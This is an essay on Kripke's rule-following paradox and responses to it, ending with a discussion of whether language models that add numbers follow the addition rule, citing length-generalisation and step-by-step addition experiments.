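The diagram can still be used to predict all 65,536 responses, including 4 for 250 + 10, and the effects of damage. If the carry from the fourth column to the fifth is blocked, for example, the device will return 16 for 24 + 8 instead of 32. But the diagram again doesn't show whether the blocked carry is damage. Processor designers block carries on purpose so that one wide adder can do several short sums at once, without an overflow in one affecting the next.

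### Finitude

Kripke argued that the same gap exists in people. He imagines a sceptic who asks what fact makes it true that someone meant addition and not quus by "+". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* counts ten kinds of fact that the sceptic considers and rejects, including mental images, inner instructions and the workings of machines. Dispositions get the longest treatment. Kripke raises three objections, concerning finitude, error and normativity, to the view that meaning addition by "+" is being disposed to answer with the sum.

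The finitude objection is that a person's dispositions cover only finitely many cases. Jones can be disposed to give the sum only for numbers that she could take in before she dies. She therefore has the same dispositions she would have if she meant skaddition, the function that matches addition for those numbers and gives 5 for all others. The eight-bit adder's dispositions cover far fewer cases. It has no response to 300 + 1, because nobody can enter 300.

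Kripke expects the reply that Jones would give the sum of any two numbers under ideal conditions. He answers that if "ideal" means she has extra brain matter and a longer life, nobody knows what she would do. She might go insane, or start answering by a quus-like rule. On the other reading, "ideal" means she has the means to carry out her intentions about very large numbers. Anyone who gives this reply is then assuming that she has a definite intention about those numbers, which is what the reply was supposed to explain.

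Boghossian, in his 1989 survey, thinks the complaint about extra brain matter proves too much. Physicists know that the volume of an ideal gas would vary inversely with its pressure, even though nobody knows everything that would be true if molecules met the conditions of the ideal gas laws. He credits this comparison to Jerry Fodor, but he doesn't think it rescues the dispositional view, because not every truth about ideal conditions gives a thing a disposition. For example, a tortoise would overtake a hare in conditions ideal for the tortoise, but that doesn't make tortoises fast.

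Blackburn used the example of a brittle glass to answer the finitude objection. If the glass is disposed to break even on Alpha Centauri, Jones may have a disposition that extends to sums she will never reach. Blackburn takes the answer she would accept to be the one she would get by repeating procedures she is disposed to use. Podlaskowski reports that Neil Tennant, like Blackburn, refused to appeal to a speaker's total dispositions. Column addition makes building on repeated procedures look attractive. Jones has only 200 different steps to learn, because a column contains two digits from 0 to 9 and either has a carry coming in or doesn't. She can be disposed to do each step correctly, and any sum, however long, is made of these steps.

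The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two objections to Blackburn's argument. The first is that "using a procedure" already means following a rule, so Blackburn assumes what he had to explain. Without that phrase, we know only that Jones's answers, as far as they go, fit both addition and skaddition. The second comes from Boghossian, in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*. A glass on Alpha Centauri would still have the same physical structure, but Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to answer questions about inaccessible numbers. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody concludes from this that she has the potential to be world champion.

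The comparison with Carlsen is a little unfair to Blackburn. Someone who adds on paper attends to one column at a time, so a longer sum takes more paper and more time, but not a larger brain. The eight-bit adder is closer to what Boghossian describes, since it would have to become a different device to return 300. But Jones has a limit too. At one column a second, without sleep, she would get through about 2.5 billion columns in eighty years. To go further she would have to stop ageing, and then she would be built differently. Adding on paper also doesn't answer the complaint about procedures, because a person who follows skaddition would take the same steps for as long as she lived.

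### Error

Kripke's second objection is that people can be disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that he means addition and gets it wrong. But if people mean whatever function their answers fit, then Smith means a function that leaves out the carrying, 28 is correct, and nobody could ever be systematically wrong.

The same difficulty arises for a machine. Kripke considers someone who builds a machine to embody the function he means. Wires melt and gears slip, so the machine will eventually depart from that function. Kripke points out that whether this is a malfunction depends on what the designer intended. A different designer might have planned to make use of the melting, and for him the machine would be working correctly. If we have to know the designer's intention before we can tell what the machine computes, we can't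 use the machine to discover his intention.

Warren (2018), in *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster*, tries to describe error without mentioning meaning or intention. ("Kripkenstein" is a nickname for Wittgenstein as Kripke presents him.) On his proposal, Jones means addition if she is stably disposed to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing is interfering with her thinking in general, such as drink, exhaustion or mind-altering chemicals in the air. Her disposition is stable if the ratio of non-sums to sums among her answers tends towards zero as she faces more questions.

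The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that Jones might fit this description and yet mean some quus-like function, in which case her answers would be wrong whenever that function differs from addition. There are infinitely many such functions, and it seems that Warren could exclude them all only by adding that Jones means addition in normal situations, which would make the account circular. I think Warren could fairly reply that the objection assumes what he denies. If meaning addition consists in having this disposition, then nobody can have the disposition and mean something else, just as nothing can be H₂O without being water.

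A more ordinary case is harder for him. Suppose a sober, rested adult learned as a child that 7 + 8 is 14, and still believes it. A random pair of digits is a 7 and an 8 about one time in fifty, so she will get about 2 per cent of random single-digit sums wrong, however many she does. In random sums of 35 columns or more, she will be wrong more often than right. Her disposition isn't stable, so by the test as it stands she doesn't mean addition. Most people would say that she means addition and has one fact wrong, especially if she would change her mind after counting out seven marbles and eight more.

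Warren could make her willingness to correct herself part of the test. He would then have to say which corrections count, since people can also be talked out of right answers. If he counts only the corrections that bring her closer to the function she means, he is again assuming what the test is supposed to establish.

### Normativity

The third objection is that what Jones means by "+" concerns how she should answer if she intends to go on using it as she has, while her dispositions concern only how she will answer. Kripke thought almost all the other objections came down to this one. He says that the relation between meaning and future action "is normative, not descriptive". A complete account of her dispositions might let us predict with certainty that she will answer 125, but it would still leave open whether she should.

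Philosophers disagree about how much this "ought" involves. Some think that meaning something by a word obliges a person to use it in certain ways, or at least permits her to use it in some ways and not in others. Kathrin Glüer, Åsa Wikforss and Anandi Hattiangadi, among others, deny that meaning is normative in any such sense. They can accept that 5 is an incorrect answer to 68 + 57 but say that whether Jones should avoid incorrect answers depends on what she wants. In *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, Boghossian explains that he had used the phrase "normativity of meaning" lightly, as a new label for a very familiar phenomenon. His earlier survey had identified that phenomenon as the fact that meaningful words have conditions of correct use.

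An adder has no obligations, but its answers can still be correct or incorrect. The answer 44 is an error in the till and correct in the turntable, although the circuits are the same, so something besides the circuit must make the difference. Even on the weakest reading of "ought", a defender of dispositions would still have to say what makes an answer correct.

### Whether addition is the more natural function

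David Lewis suggested in 1983 that part of the answer lies in the functions themselves. He held that some properties are more natural than others because the things that have them really are alike. Instances of adding are all alike in a way that instances of quadding are not, because quus does one thing below 57 and another from 57 up. On his view, when everything about a person fits several functions, she means the most natural of them. This would settle whether Jones means addition or skaddition without any difference in Jones's head. Lewis also needed natural properties for his theory of the laws of nature, so he did not invent them just to solve this problem.

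Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness could cover both the properties in scientific laws and the functions of arithmetic. Counting the states a machine needs is one possible measure, and it favours the plain adder over the adder with a lock in it, but it isn't obviously related to what makes green a more natural property than grue.

The Stanford Encyclopedia also raises a difficulty about knowledge, drawing on Kripke and Crispin Wright. Jones knows at once that 125 is the answer that fits what she means by "+", without working it out from her past sums and a theory of natural functions. Lewis could reply that naturalness may fix what she means without her thinking about it, just as the chemistry of water fixes what people are drinking whether or not they know any chemistry. That reply is reasonable, but people have no special authority about the chemistry of water, whereas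 we normally take Jones's word for what she means.

William Child regards Lewis's view as a form of platonism about meaning. In the picture that McDowell attacked, following a rule requires both rails and a mechanism that can engage with them. Lewis seems to keep the rails without the mechanism, since the structure of reality determines that Jones means addition, whatever is going on inside her. Critics object that this gives her no part in choosing what she means.

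Naturalness is also little help with the eight-bit adder. Addition modulo 256, unlike quus, is a standard mathematical operation, and it fits all 65,536 responses. If we chose the most natural function that fits them, we would choose addition modulo 256 for both the turntable and the till, and the customer would owe 44p. Lewis would presumably want to take the shopkeeper's purposes into account, but then those purposes, rather than naturalness, would determine which rule the till follows.

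### What the mechanism is for

The philosopher Ruth Millikan thinks that a naturalist, someone who wants to find a place for meaning among the facts of nature, owes Kripke's sceptic an answer. Her own answer, in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990), starts from purposes. As the lecture handout *Response to Kripke* (2020) explains her view, someone trying to follow a rule has the purpose of following it, and her actions are right or wrong depending on whether they agree with that purpose. But a person can't have all her purposes by representing them in her mind, because pursuing a represented purpose is itself a purposeful activity, so some purposes must exist without anyone representing them.

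Millikan finds standards for correct behaviour in biology. A male hoverfly intercepts a passing female by turning through an angle that depends on how fast her image moves across his eye. He has no formula in mind, but he is still supposed to conform to this rule because his ancestors caught females by conforming to it. He can break the rule, for instance if he has a damaged nerve, and he can also conform to it and still fail if he is chasing something other than a female.

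A sceptic can invent a "quoverfly" rule, which matches the hoverfly's rule for chasing females except that the fly must destroy itself if the image moves at a speed within some small range that has never actually occurred. Every successful chase in history fits both rules. Millikan's answer, quoted in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that the fly has no biological purpose to follow the quoverfly rule, because matching that rule wasn't what enabled his ancestors to catch females. The notes suggest that, in the same way, our predecessors did not survive by following quus.

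This account handles error much better than the dispositional view. A heart that beats irregularly is disposed to beat irregularly, but its function is still to pump blood. If we replace evolution with design, the account also gives the natural verdict about the two adders. The chips are identical, but a manufacturer made one to total prices and the other to keep track of an angle, and the standard for each comes from that history. According to the MIT notes, Millikan and Kripke agree that "external" reasons make it the case that we mean plus.

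I am less sure that her answer rules out every rival. The hoverfly's ancestors also conformed to a third rule, which specifies how to turn only at the speeds that have occurred, and it explains each of their successes just as well. One may prefer the unrestricted rule because it is simpler, but then simplicity, not natural selection, excludes the rival, as it did for Lewis. Skaddition raises the same problem, because no ancestor of ours gained or lost anything by the answer to a sum that takes longer than a lifetime. A defender could say that evolution gave people a general capacity to pick up the patterns their teachers display, and that Jones used it to learn "+", but the sceptic will ask which pattern her teachers displayed.

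### Meaning as a fact of its own kind

Perhaps the search has failed because there is nothing more basic to find. On this view, it is simply a fact about Jones that she means addition by "+", and one cannot restate it as a fact about neurons, dispositions or evolutionary history. Barry Stroud describes this view as giving up the attempt to explain meaning from outside, in terms that don't already assume that people mean and understand things.

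Kripke briefly discussed the idea and called it desperate, although he admitted it might in a sense be irrefutable. His first complaint is that it leaves the state mysterious, since Jones is supposed to be confident that she is in it without observing herself or having any special feeling. His second is that the state is in a finite mind yet has to cover endless cases that Jones has never considered. He couldn't see how any finite state could rule out a quus-like interpretation. The solution he attributed to Wittgenstein did without such a state and relied on agreement with a community.

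Colin McGinn replied that Kripke had no right to assume that talk of meaning must be reducible to talk of something else. Boghossian similarly objects that calling the state mysterious is not yet an argument, and that Kripke needed to show that something is wrong with irreducible facts of this sort. Boghossian is sympathetic to the view that there are such facts, but he finds it implausible for words and thinks the irreducible facts are about the contents of thoughts.

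He has since drawn a stronger conclusion from the finitude objection. He argues that if it is a definite fact that Jones means addition and not skaddition, then facts about meaning do not supervene on facts of other kinds, so two people could be alike in every other respect and still mean different things. If so, the neuroscientists could finish their diagram of the pupil's brain, add his whole history and everything around him, and still lack the fact they were looking for. Not everyone who thinks meaning is irreducible goes this far. Child, for example, argues that the view doesn't require it.

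Boghossian's later work contains an argument that an irreducible state can't guide anyone. Suppose Jones accepts the rule for addition and is asked to add 68 and 57. To reach 125, she has to infer what the rule requires in this case. But inferring is itself following a rule, so she would need to infer what that further rule requires, and so on without end. Wright reaches a similar difficulty by another route, and concludes that in the most basic cases we are not really guided by anything.

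Alexander Miller, drawing on McDowell, says that when Jones applies a rule she has mastered, no inference or other step has to come between accepting the rule and applying it. This stops the regress, and it fits what adding is like for most people most of the time. It also means the neuroscientists would be wrong to look in their diagram for the place where the pupil consults his rule and finds that 1002 comes next.

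## Understanding seen in behaviour and practice instead of inferred

If the pupil writes 1002 without first consulting a rule in his head, his teacher may not need to find anything hidden there before saying that he understands. Several philosophers have concluded that her only mistake would be to think of his understanding as something behind what he does, though they disagree about where she should look instead.

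### "Now I can go on"

In §§154–155 Wittgenstein returns to B, who says "Now I can go on!" when he thinks of the formula for the series that A is writing. Having the formula in mind isn't enough for understanding. But if anything has to stand behind the formula, Wittgenstein says, it is the circumstances that justify B in saying he can go on, such as having learned algebra and used such formulas before, rather than a further process. If the same formula had occurred to someone who knew no algebra, he would have had no right to say he could go on, whatever he felt.

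B need not think about his algebra lessons when he says he can go on, and he isn't describing them. Wittgenstein suggests in §180 that B's words are more like a signal, and that other people judge whether he used it rightly by what he does next. If B then hesitates and gets stuck, we might say that he was wrong, or that he could go on then but can't now. Wittgenstein thinks we will say different things in different cases.

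The man with the closed watch might object that the algebra lessons are only more evidence about a hidden state, just as the maker's name on the dial is more evidence about the gears. To answer him, we need a reason to think that circumstances such as these lessons are part of what understanding is, or part of what the word "understanding" means.

### Ryle on knowing how

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), treated understanding as an ability, a kind of knowing how. He argued against the idea that an intelligent action consists of an inner act of considering a rule followed by an outer act of applying it. Considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly. If every intelligent act needed an earlier act of considering a rule, that act would need one too, and nobody could ever begin.

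Ryle compared people who look for the mind behind the performance to a visitor who has seen Oxford's colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the University is. The University is the way the buildings he has seen are organised, not another building. On this view, a pupil's understanding is not one more event alongside his sums, explanations and corrections.

One right answer doesn't show that someone has an ability. To judge whether a marksman's bull's-eye was luck, onlookers consider his other shots, his excuses for the misses and the advice he gives his neighbour. Ryle thought that no single sign was decisive but that a modest collection was usually enough. He also distinguished skill from habit, because a skilled person adjusts to what happened last time. A pupil who understands "add 2" can start from 7, count backwards, find a missing number and tell a classmate why 1004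 is wrong after 1000.

The onlookers still draw an inference from the shots they have seen to shots they have not. Ryle accepted that. He called statements about abilities "inference tickets", which entitle people to infer some facts about what a person does from others. But he rejected the inference to a hidden cause, which the calculation with ten sums did not use either.

Block's conversation machine is a problem for this account. It has a sensible reply to everything, including questions about its earlier mistakes, so it seems to have the ability. Ryle could say that the machine never learns from one reply to the next, but that is a fact about how it produces its replies, which nobody could discover from the replies themselves. The ability view is most convincing for creatures we already know don't work like the machine.

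### Criteria and pretence

Wittgenstein called something a criterion if the meaning of a word makes it grounds for applying that word, and a symptom if experience has shown that it accompanies what the word describes. His example in the *Blue Book* is angina, in the sense of a throat infection. If doctors define angina as an inflammation caused by a certain bacillus, the bacillus is the criterion and a sore throat is a symptom. Working out unfamiliar sums, checking them and explaining them are criteria for understanding addition. Nobody had to discover by experiment that they go with it, and anyone who doubted that they counted in its favour would not know what "understanding addition" meant.

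Finding the bacillus settles the matter, but meeting the criteria for understanding usually doesn't. A boy might do all these things with the help of an earpiece and an accomplice, and when the teacher finds the earpiece she will take back what she said. Philosophers call such grounds defeasible. *Second thoughts about criteria* (Wright 1984) lists defeasibility among five features that orthodox interpreters attribute to criteria. The other four are that criteria are public, that there are usually several for any one claim, that they are necessarily good evidence for the claim and so help to fix its content, and that someone who recognises that they are satisfied can have knowledge that no sceptic can undermine. Wright doubts whether the idea, as ordinarily interpreted, is coherent, mainly because of defeasibility. It is hard to see how grounds that a later discovery could always overturn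 would answer a sceptic.

McDowell pressed this difficulty in "Criteria, Defeasibility, and Knowledge" (1982), and his argument applies easily to a classroom. Anna teaches an honest pupil, Beth teaches the boy with the earpiece, and both teachers seem to have the same evidence. Beth doesn't know that her pupil understands, because he doesn't. If Anna's grounds are no better than Beth's, the teachers differ only in something about their pupils that neither can observe, and Anna seems merely lucky to be right. On McDowell's view, Anna's grounds are better. She sees that her pupil understands, while Beth only seems to see it, because the boy only appeared to satisfy the criteria. Philosophers call this kind of view disjunctivism, which holds that an appearance is either a fact that someone perceives or a mere appearance, and that the two provide different evidence.

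McDowell needs something like this because his argument against the pictured state would otherwise also count against his own view. A finite run of numbers is compatible with the absence of that state, but it is equally compatible with the absence of understanding, however one conceives of understanding. If Anna had only the numbers to go on, his argument would count against her claim to know that her pupil understands. McDowell avoids this result by holding that she has more than the numbers to go on.

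Dennis (2014), in *Criteria for indefeasible knowledge*, argues that this reply to the sceptic succeeds only if one accepts the version of disjunctivism that Duncan Pritchard defends. That version appears to conflict with the common belief that genuine and illusory experiences are indistinguishable. But the sceptical inference that McDowell wants to block starts from that belief, so Dennis suggests that McDowell's premises are inconsistent. A defender might answer that being unable to tell two states apart when in one of them doesn't mean being unable to do so when in the other. People who are awake generally know that they are awake, even though people who are fast asleep can't tell that they are asleep. This answer may not help Anna much if she remembers that another boy fooled her in exactly this way last year.

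### Signposts, customs and forms of life

In §198 Wittgenstein asks how a rule can show anyone what to do when, on some interpretation, any action agrees with it. Someone who doesn't know how to read a signpost could consult a second sign that explains the first, but then he would need to know how to read that one. Wittgenstein says that a person goes by a signpost only in so far as people use signposts regularly, as a custom. He adds in §199 that there could not have been just one occasion on which one person followed a rule. In §201 he concludes that there is a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and in §202 he calls following a rule a practice.

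An example in §200 shows how much the surroundings matter. Two members of a tribe that has no games sit down at a chessboard and make the moves of a game, with all the thoughts that chess players have. We would say that they were playing chess. Wittgenstein then imagines that they yell and stamp their feet instead, in a way that somebody could translate into a game of chess. He asks what right we would have to say that they were playing.

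McDowell develops these remarks in "Wittgenstein on Following a Rule" (1984). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that if we look for a fact that gives the pupil the right interpretation, either every interpretation needs another, or there has to be a magical one that nobody could interpret differently. McDowell avoids both problems by appealing to training. A trained person simply goes the way the signpost points, and this counts as following it because the training introduced him to a custom. People who share a language can hear what others mean in their words without having to work it out from the sounds.

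In *Wittgenstein on Going On*, Ginsborg describes how McDowell contrasts this position with a "sideways-on" view, the view from outside the practice. McDowell agrees that nobody looking at a page of numbers from outside could tell which rule the writer was following, because the numbers fit indefinitely many rules. But he denies that people inside the practice have to start from so little.

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell uses a passage by the American philosopher Stanley Cavell to explain what the teacher's confidence rests on. People learn words in certain contexts, and others then expect them to carry the words into new ones. Cavell says that nothing ensures they will, or that they will all do it in the same way. They mostly do because they share interests, feelings, and a sense of what is funny, what is outrageous, what is similar to what else, and when a remark is a rebuke or an explanation.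 Cavell takes this to be what Wittgenstein means by "forms of life".

Cavell calls the thought that only shared reactions keep people on course terrifying, and McDowell compares the terror to vertigo. On that view, 1002 can begin to look like a number people merely happen to agree on. McDowell thinks people take refuge from the vertigo in the myth of the mechanism and the rails. His cure is to stop trying to judge the practice from outside, because nobody can be wholeheartedly engaged in adding and also detached enough to ask whether it is an illusion.

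McDowell applies the same cure to cases where there is no formula. When two people disagree about whether an action was kind, one of them may run out of arguments and say "But don't you see?" McDowell holds that there can be something to see even if no unstated formula would settle the dispute, since even the "+2" series depends on people's sense of what is similar to what.

### Whether the facts then depend on us

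Dodd objects that in 1984 McDowell gave human practices a role they don't have. McDowell's example was the truism that the sentence "Diamonds are hard" is true just in case diamonds are hard. He wrote that people are "involved" even in the second half, which is about the stones. Dodd takes him to mean that facts about how people speak and think partly explain what it is for diamonds to be hard. This would be a form of idealism, which most people would reject because diamonds would have been hard even if nobody had ever spoken.

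McDowell holds that a rule determines what is correct in new cases before anyone has judged them, so people's acceptance of an answer is not what makes it right. But he also denies that the rule does this without any help from us, and Dodd complains that he never says what that help is.

Dodd's own solution separates the question of which rule people follow from the question of what the rule requires. Human nature and training explain why people follow "add 2" and not the rule that leads to 1004. They don't explain why "add 2" requires 1002 after 1000, because a rule just is a certain pattern of correct use. Dodd therefore keeps the image of rails. Wright (2007), in *Rule-Following without Reasons*, thinks such answers only move the puzzle, since one can still ask how people create something that carries instructions for endless cases they have never considered. Dodd thinks this needs no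 explanation. His distinction does seem to remove the worry about diamonds, but the teacher already knew what "add 2" requires and wanted to know whether her pupil was following it.

### Kripke's sceptical solution

Kripke's sceptic concluded that no fact about Jones makes it true that she means addition. A "straight" solution would produce the missing fact. On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein offers a "sceptical" solution. He accepts that there is no such fact and argues that people's ordinary talk about meaning never needed one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considers when people may properly say that Jones means addition, and how saying so is useful to them.

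Other people may say that Jones means addition by "plus" if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. Saying so is useful because they have to deal with her. In Kripke's example, a customer hands a grocer a slip marked "five red apples", and the grocer counts to five, handing over an apple at each number. Each depends on the other to use the words in the same way. If Jones began answering 5 to sums like 68 + 57, people would stop saying that she meant addition, and they would be unwise to rely on her to add up a bill.

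On this account, a page of correct sums entitles the teacher to say that the pupil means addition, but it doesn't reveal a fact about him that makes this true. McDowell, by contrast, holds that it is a fact that the pupil means addition, and that other people in the practice can know it.

Kripke concludes that nobody considered in isolation can follow a rule. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island since birth, may feel sure that a blue thing is "green". Whatever seems right to him is right, so he can't make a mistake. Once he belongs to a community, others can tell him he is wrong.

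Blackburn replies that a community is no better off than an individual. Its members are finite too, so all their answers together fit skaddition as well as addition, and whatever seems right to everyone will be right by the community's standard. Crusoe can also check what he says today against marks he made last month. Boghossian argues that one could state the conditions for saying that someone means addition without mentioning other people. Goldfarb objects that the conditions only describe how people are inclined to respond, not how they ought to respond.

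Communities make mistakes. In 1873 William Shanks published π to 707 decimal places, and his value remained the longest until the 1940s, when D. F. Ferguson found that it was wrong from the 528th place onwards. Wittgenstein denies in §241 that agreement decides what is true, and says that people agree in the language they use, not in their opinions. Kripke's defender can also point out that the sceptical solution concerns when people may call an answer right. It need not imply that Shanks's digits were right in 1900, only that nobody yet had grounds to call them wrong. But if he adds that people would have rejected the digits had they repeated the calculation, he is appealing to what they would do in better conditions, and Kripke rejected that kind of appeal as an explanation of what Jones means.

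Agreement also seems to need explaining. If millions of children see a few examples and then all write 1002, something in them presumably makes them do it, which suggests a hidden state after all. Kripke treats the agreement as a brute fact. Wright, interpreting Wittgenstein, says that the myth of the rails tries to explain the agreement, whereas there would be no rules without it. Psychologists can still look for a cause on either view. But a tribe whose members all wrote 1004 would also have a cause for their agreement, so finding ours would explain why we agree on 1002 without showing that 1002 is correct.

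### Ginsborg on the next step

In *Wittgenstein on Going On*, Ginsborg argues that McDowell, Kripke and Wright all mistakenly assume that a person can recognise 1002 as correct only by grasping a rule that requires it. But the pupil in Wittgenstein's example copied numerals and learned to write the number series before anyone taught him the signs "+1" and "+2". If children come to grasp rules through exercises like these, the exercises can't depend on their having grasped the rules already.

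Ginsborg finds simpler cases in Wittgenstein's other writings. One child learns to clap when an adult claps. Another sees one dot, then two, then three, and goes on to draw four. Ginsborg holds that such a child takes her next step to be appropriate to what came before, although she has no rule in mind. Ginsborg calls this "primitive normativity". It lets the child answer the sceptic, who says that she might have been following some odd rule all along. She can reply that 1002 fits the numbers she has written, whatever rule she was following.

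Ginsborg argues against the suggestion that the child is following a very general rule, "do the same as before". Children also have to learn the word "same" from examples, she replies, and could not do so unless they could already take some steps to be appropriate. People can also be sure of a step without being sure that it is the same as the last one. Someone writing 1, 3, 5, 7 may wonder whether he is doing the same thing each time. Wittgenstein imagines a man who squares each number correctly up to 99, writes 20,000 for the square of 100, and insists that he did the same with 100 as with 99.

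Adrian Haddock worried that this leads to a regress, since children have to learn the word "correct" too. Ginsborg answers that they learn it from a teacher who says "right" in an encouraging tone, or says "no" and holds them back, and not by continuing a series of examples. Children respond to such signs naturally, as they do to a pointing finger.

The pupil who writes 1004 also takes his step to be appropriate. Ginsborg says he is wrong because 1004 does not fit what he wrote before, but she does not explain further what fitting is. A sceptic who was not satisfied with rules is unlikely to accept this. Her account does have an advantage over McDowell's, since he says a good deal about people who share a practice but much less about how a child enters one.

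### Wright on following a rule without reasons

A chess player can work out whether she may castle. Under the rules, she may if neither her king nor the rook has moved, the squares between them are empty, and no opposing piece attacks the king or those squares. She checks that these conditions hold and concludes that she may castle. Wright calls this the *modus ponens* model, after the logician's name for arguing from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". A player who castles illegally may still fully understand the rule, since she may have forgotten that her king moved earlier. Wright argues that something similar is true of every rule. Understanding "add 2" never guarantees by itself that someone will write the right number, because he can always lose his place.

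The model fails for simple words. To apply it to "red", we would need a rule of the form "if a thing is such-and-such, it is correct to call it red", and the only description that can replace "such-and-such" is "red". A speaker could use the rule only if she already had the concept it was supposed to give her. Wright compares this to Augustine's account of language-learning, which Wittgenstein criticises at the start of the *Investigations*. In that account, the child seems to already have a language of its own.

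Wright concludes that in such basic cases the speaker has no knowledge of the rule behind her competence that gives her reasons for what she says: "The knowledge is the competence". He takes this to be the meaning of Wittgenstein's remark in §219 that he obeys the rule blindly. If Wright is correct, it is a mistake to look for a state that guides the speaker in these cases, because there isn't one.

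Most people would object that they do have a reason for calling a tomato red, which is the way it looks. Wright thinks that a look could be a reason, without bringing the model back, only if experiences already contained concepts, as McDowell claims in *Mind and World* (1994). He is wary of this claim because it seems to deny experience to babies and animals, and because it is unclear how the concepts would get into the experience.

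It may be better to set a lower standard for what counts as being guided by a rule. Wright allows that even basic rule-following involves intention and a willingness to accept correction. A pupil who adds without reasons may still stop, look again and cross out 1004 when somebody points to it, and a teacher can see whether he does.

### A stranger who adds

Suppose an explorer meets a solitary creature that gives the right answer to any sum she writes in the sand. It never counts anything or checks its work, and it does not react when she writes a wrong answer beside its own.

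Ryle would probably say that the creature has an ability, but one so narrow that it hardly amounts to understanding addition. It would not matter to him that the creature lives alone. Colin McGinn, Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, who all reject Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, agree that a solitary creature can have a practice, as long as it acts in a regular way on many occasions.

Kripke allowed that we can call Crusoe a rule-follower, but said that in doing so we take him into our community and judge him by our standards. The explorer could do the same for the creature, because its answers agree with hers however many cases she tries. If she began to rely on it to do her accounts, it would be useful for her to say that it meant addition. The creature's indifference to mistakes would matter only if it led to answers she would not give.

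The creature's indifference matters a great deal to Ginsborg, because it shows no sign of taking 125 to be the appropriate answer. Wright would object that the creature shows no willingness to accept correction, though he could hardly object that it gives no reasons.

McDowell's view is the hardest to apply. The creature has had no training in our customs, and the explorer sees it from sideways on, so she isn't entitled to hear its answers as she would hear a child's. But it is unclear how much people have to share before they can see each other adding. Cavell's list of what people share includes a sense of humour, which isn't necessary for arithmetic. The explorer also can't rely on a shared human nature when she expects the creature to go on to 1002, so she has good reason, unlike the teacher, to wonder what is inside it. She might wonder less if it began counting her coconuts and objected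 when she wrote 1004.

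## Attributing understanding to artificial systems from their answers

Anyone who asks a chatbot to do a sum is in much the same position as the explorer with her solitary creature. The large language model behind the chatbot learned to predict how texts continue, through repeated small changes to its weights. Given "68 + 57 =", it will usually continue with 125. It did not grow up among people who add, so we can't use what we know about children to interpret its right answer, the way a teacher interprets a pupil's. But unlike the explorer, researchers can choose which sums a network sees in training, test it on thousands of others, and examine the calculations inside it.

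### Sums longer than any in training

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's argument to language models. A model's training data take the place of a person's past uses of "plus", and because they are finite, they fit endlessly many quus-like rival rules. Researchers often look to out-of-distribution cases, inputs of a kind absent from the training data, for proof that a model has learned a rule. But any tested set of cases is also finite, so success still leaves rival rules that nobody has tested.

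This would be equally true of a model that never made a mistake, or of a person. Barman and his co-authors think a person is better placed because other people keep correcting her, while a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) only records past judgements about fixed cases.

Their experiments address the more ordinary question of whether models do go on correctly. In one, they gave six fairly small models extra training on sums with numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on slightly longer numbers. They counted an answer as right only if every digit was right. The table shows some of the results.

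| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct up to that length | Correct at 1–2 digits more | Correct at 3–4 digits more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.67% | 15.85% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with marked columns | 20 digits | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |

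Occasional slips can't explain these figures. Lucie-7B's score at the trained lengths is consistent with a slip in roughly one column in a thousand. At that rate it would still get about 97 per cent of 32-digit sums right, but it got only 13.6 per cent right at 31 and 32 digits. It computes a quus-like function that agrees with addition almost everywhere up to 30 digits and then departs from it. Ordinary training produced this function, whereas Kripke had to invent his. Someone who knows this isn't justified in adopting the teacher's odds of 900 to 1 in favour of addition.

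It is less clear that the failures show a lack of understanding. A longer sum tests whether a model can keep track of a longer numeral as well as whether it can add, and Barman and colleagues say that their experiments don't fully separate the two. In the row with marked columns, each digit came with a label for its column. The labels contain no instructions for adding or carrying, yet they raised the score on the longest sums from zero to 34 per cent. So at least part of the trouble was in lining up the digits, and a pupil who understands addition may also lose his place in a 24-digit sum.

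### A rule in the prompt

Barman and colleagues hold that two abilities, abstraction and recursion, could take a learner beyond a finite set of examples. Abstraction means replacing particular values with variables, and recursion means applying a procedure again to its own result. They tested abstraction in ten openly available models, with 135 million to 70 billion weights, and recursive addition in five.

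A test of abstraction used 214 pairs of school problems. In one, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write the formula (a − b − c)d, then use it for a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. Two models scored 91.6 and 90.2 per cent when they solved the second problem directly, but 86.9 and 72.0 per cent when they had to use the formula.

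Much larger quantities, of up to 13 digits, reduced the score of the better of the two, Qwen3-32B, to 43.5 per cent. This drop is weak evidence about abstraction, because the model scored 45.3 per cent when it was given the same quantities already matched to variables, but no formula. The big numbers seem to have caused most of the difficulty.

In the more revealing recursion test, the prompt contained a complete procedure for adding: take the last digit of each number, add them and the carry, write down the result's last digit, and repeat with what remains. Each model had to write out every step and then the sum. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 with 35-digit numbers. If it had the same small chance of a slip in every column, its accuracy would fall from 90 per cent at five digits to about 48 per cent at 35, because there are seven times as many columns and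 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. Its answers alone therefore look much like those of someone who follows the procedure and sometimes slips.

The model's written steps usually did not lead to its correct answers. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote a 0 in every column of the result and finished with working that leads to 100,000, but then gave the correct answer, 96,460. It got 594 of 1,000 sums of various lengths right, and in only 28 of these did the answer match the working. (The paper is inconsistent about how often the working was entirely correct. Its main text gives 24 of the 90 correct five-digit sums, while an appendix gives none.) Most of the correct answers must therefore have come about in some other way, so the model was not following the rule stated in the prompt, even though its answers accorded with it.

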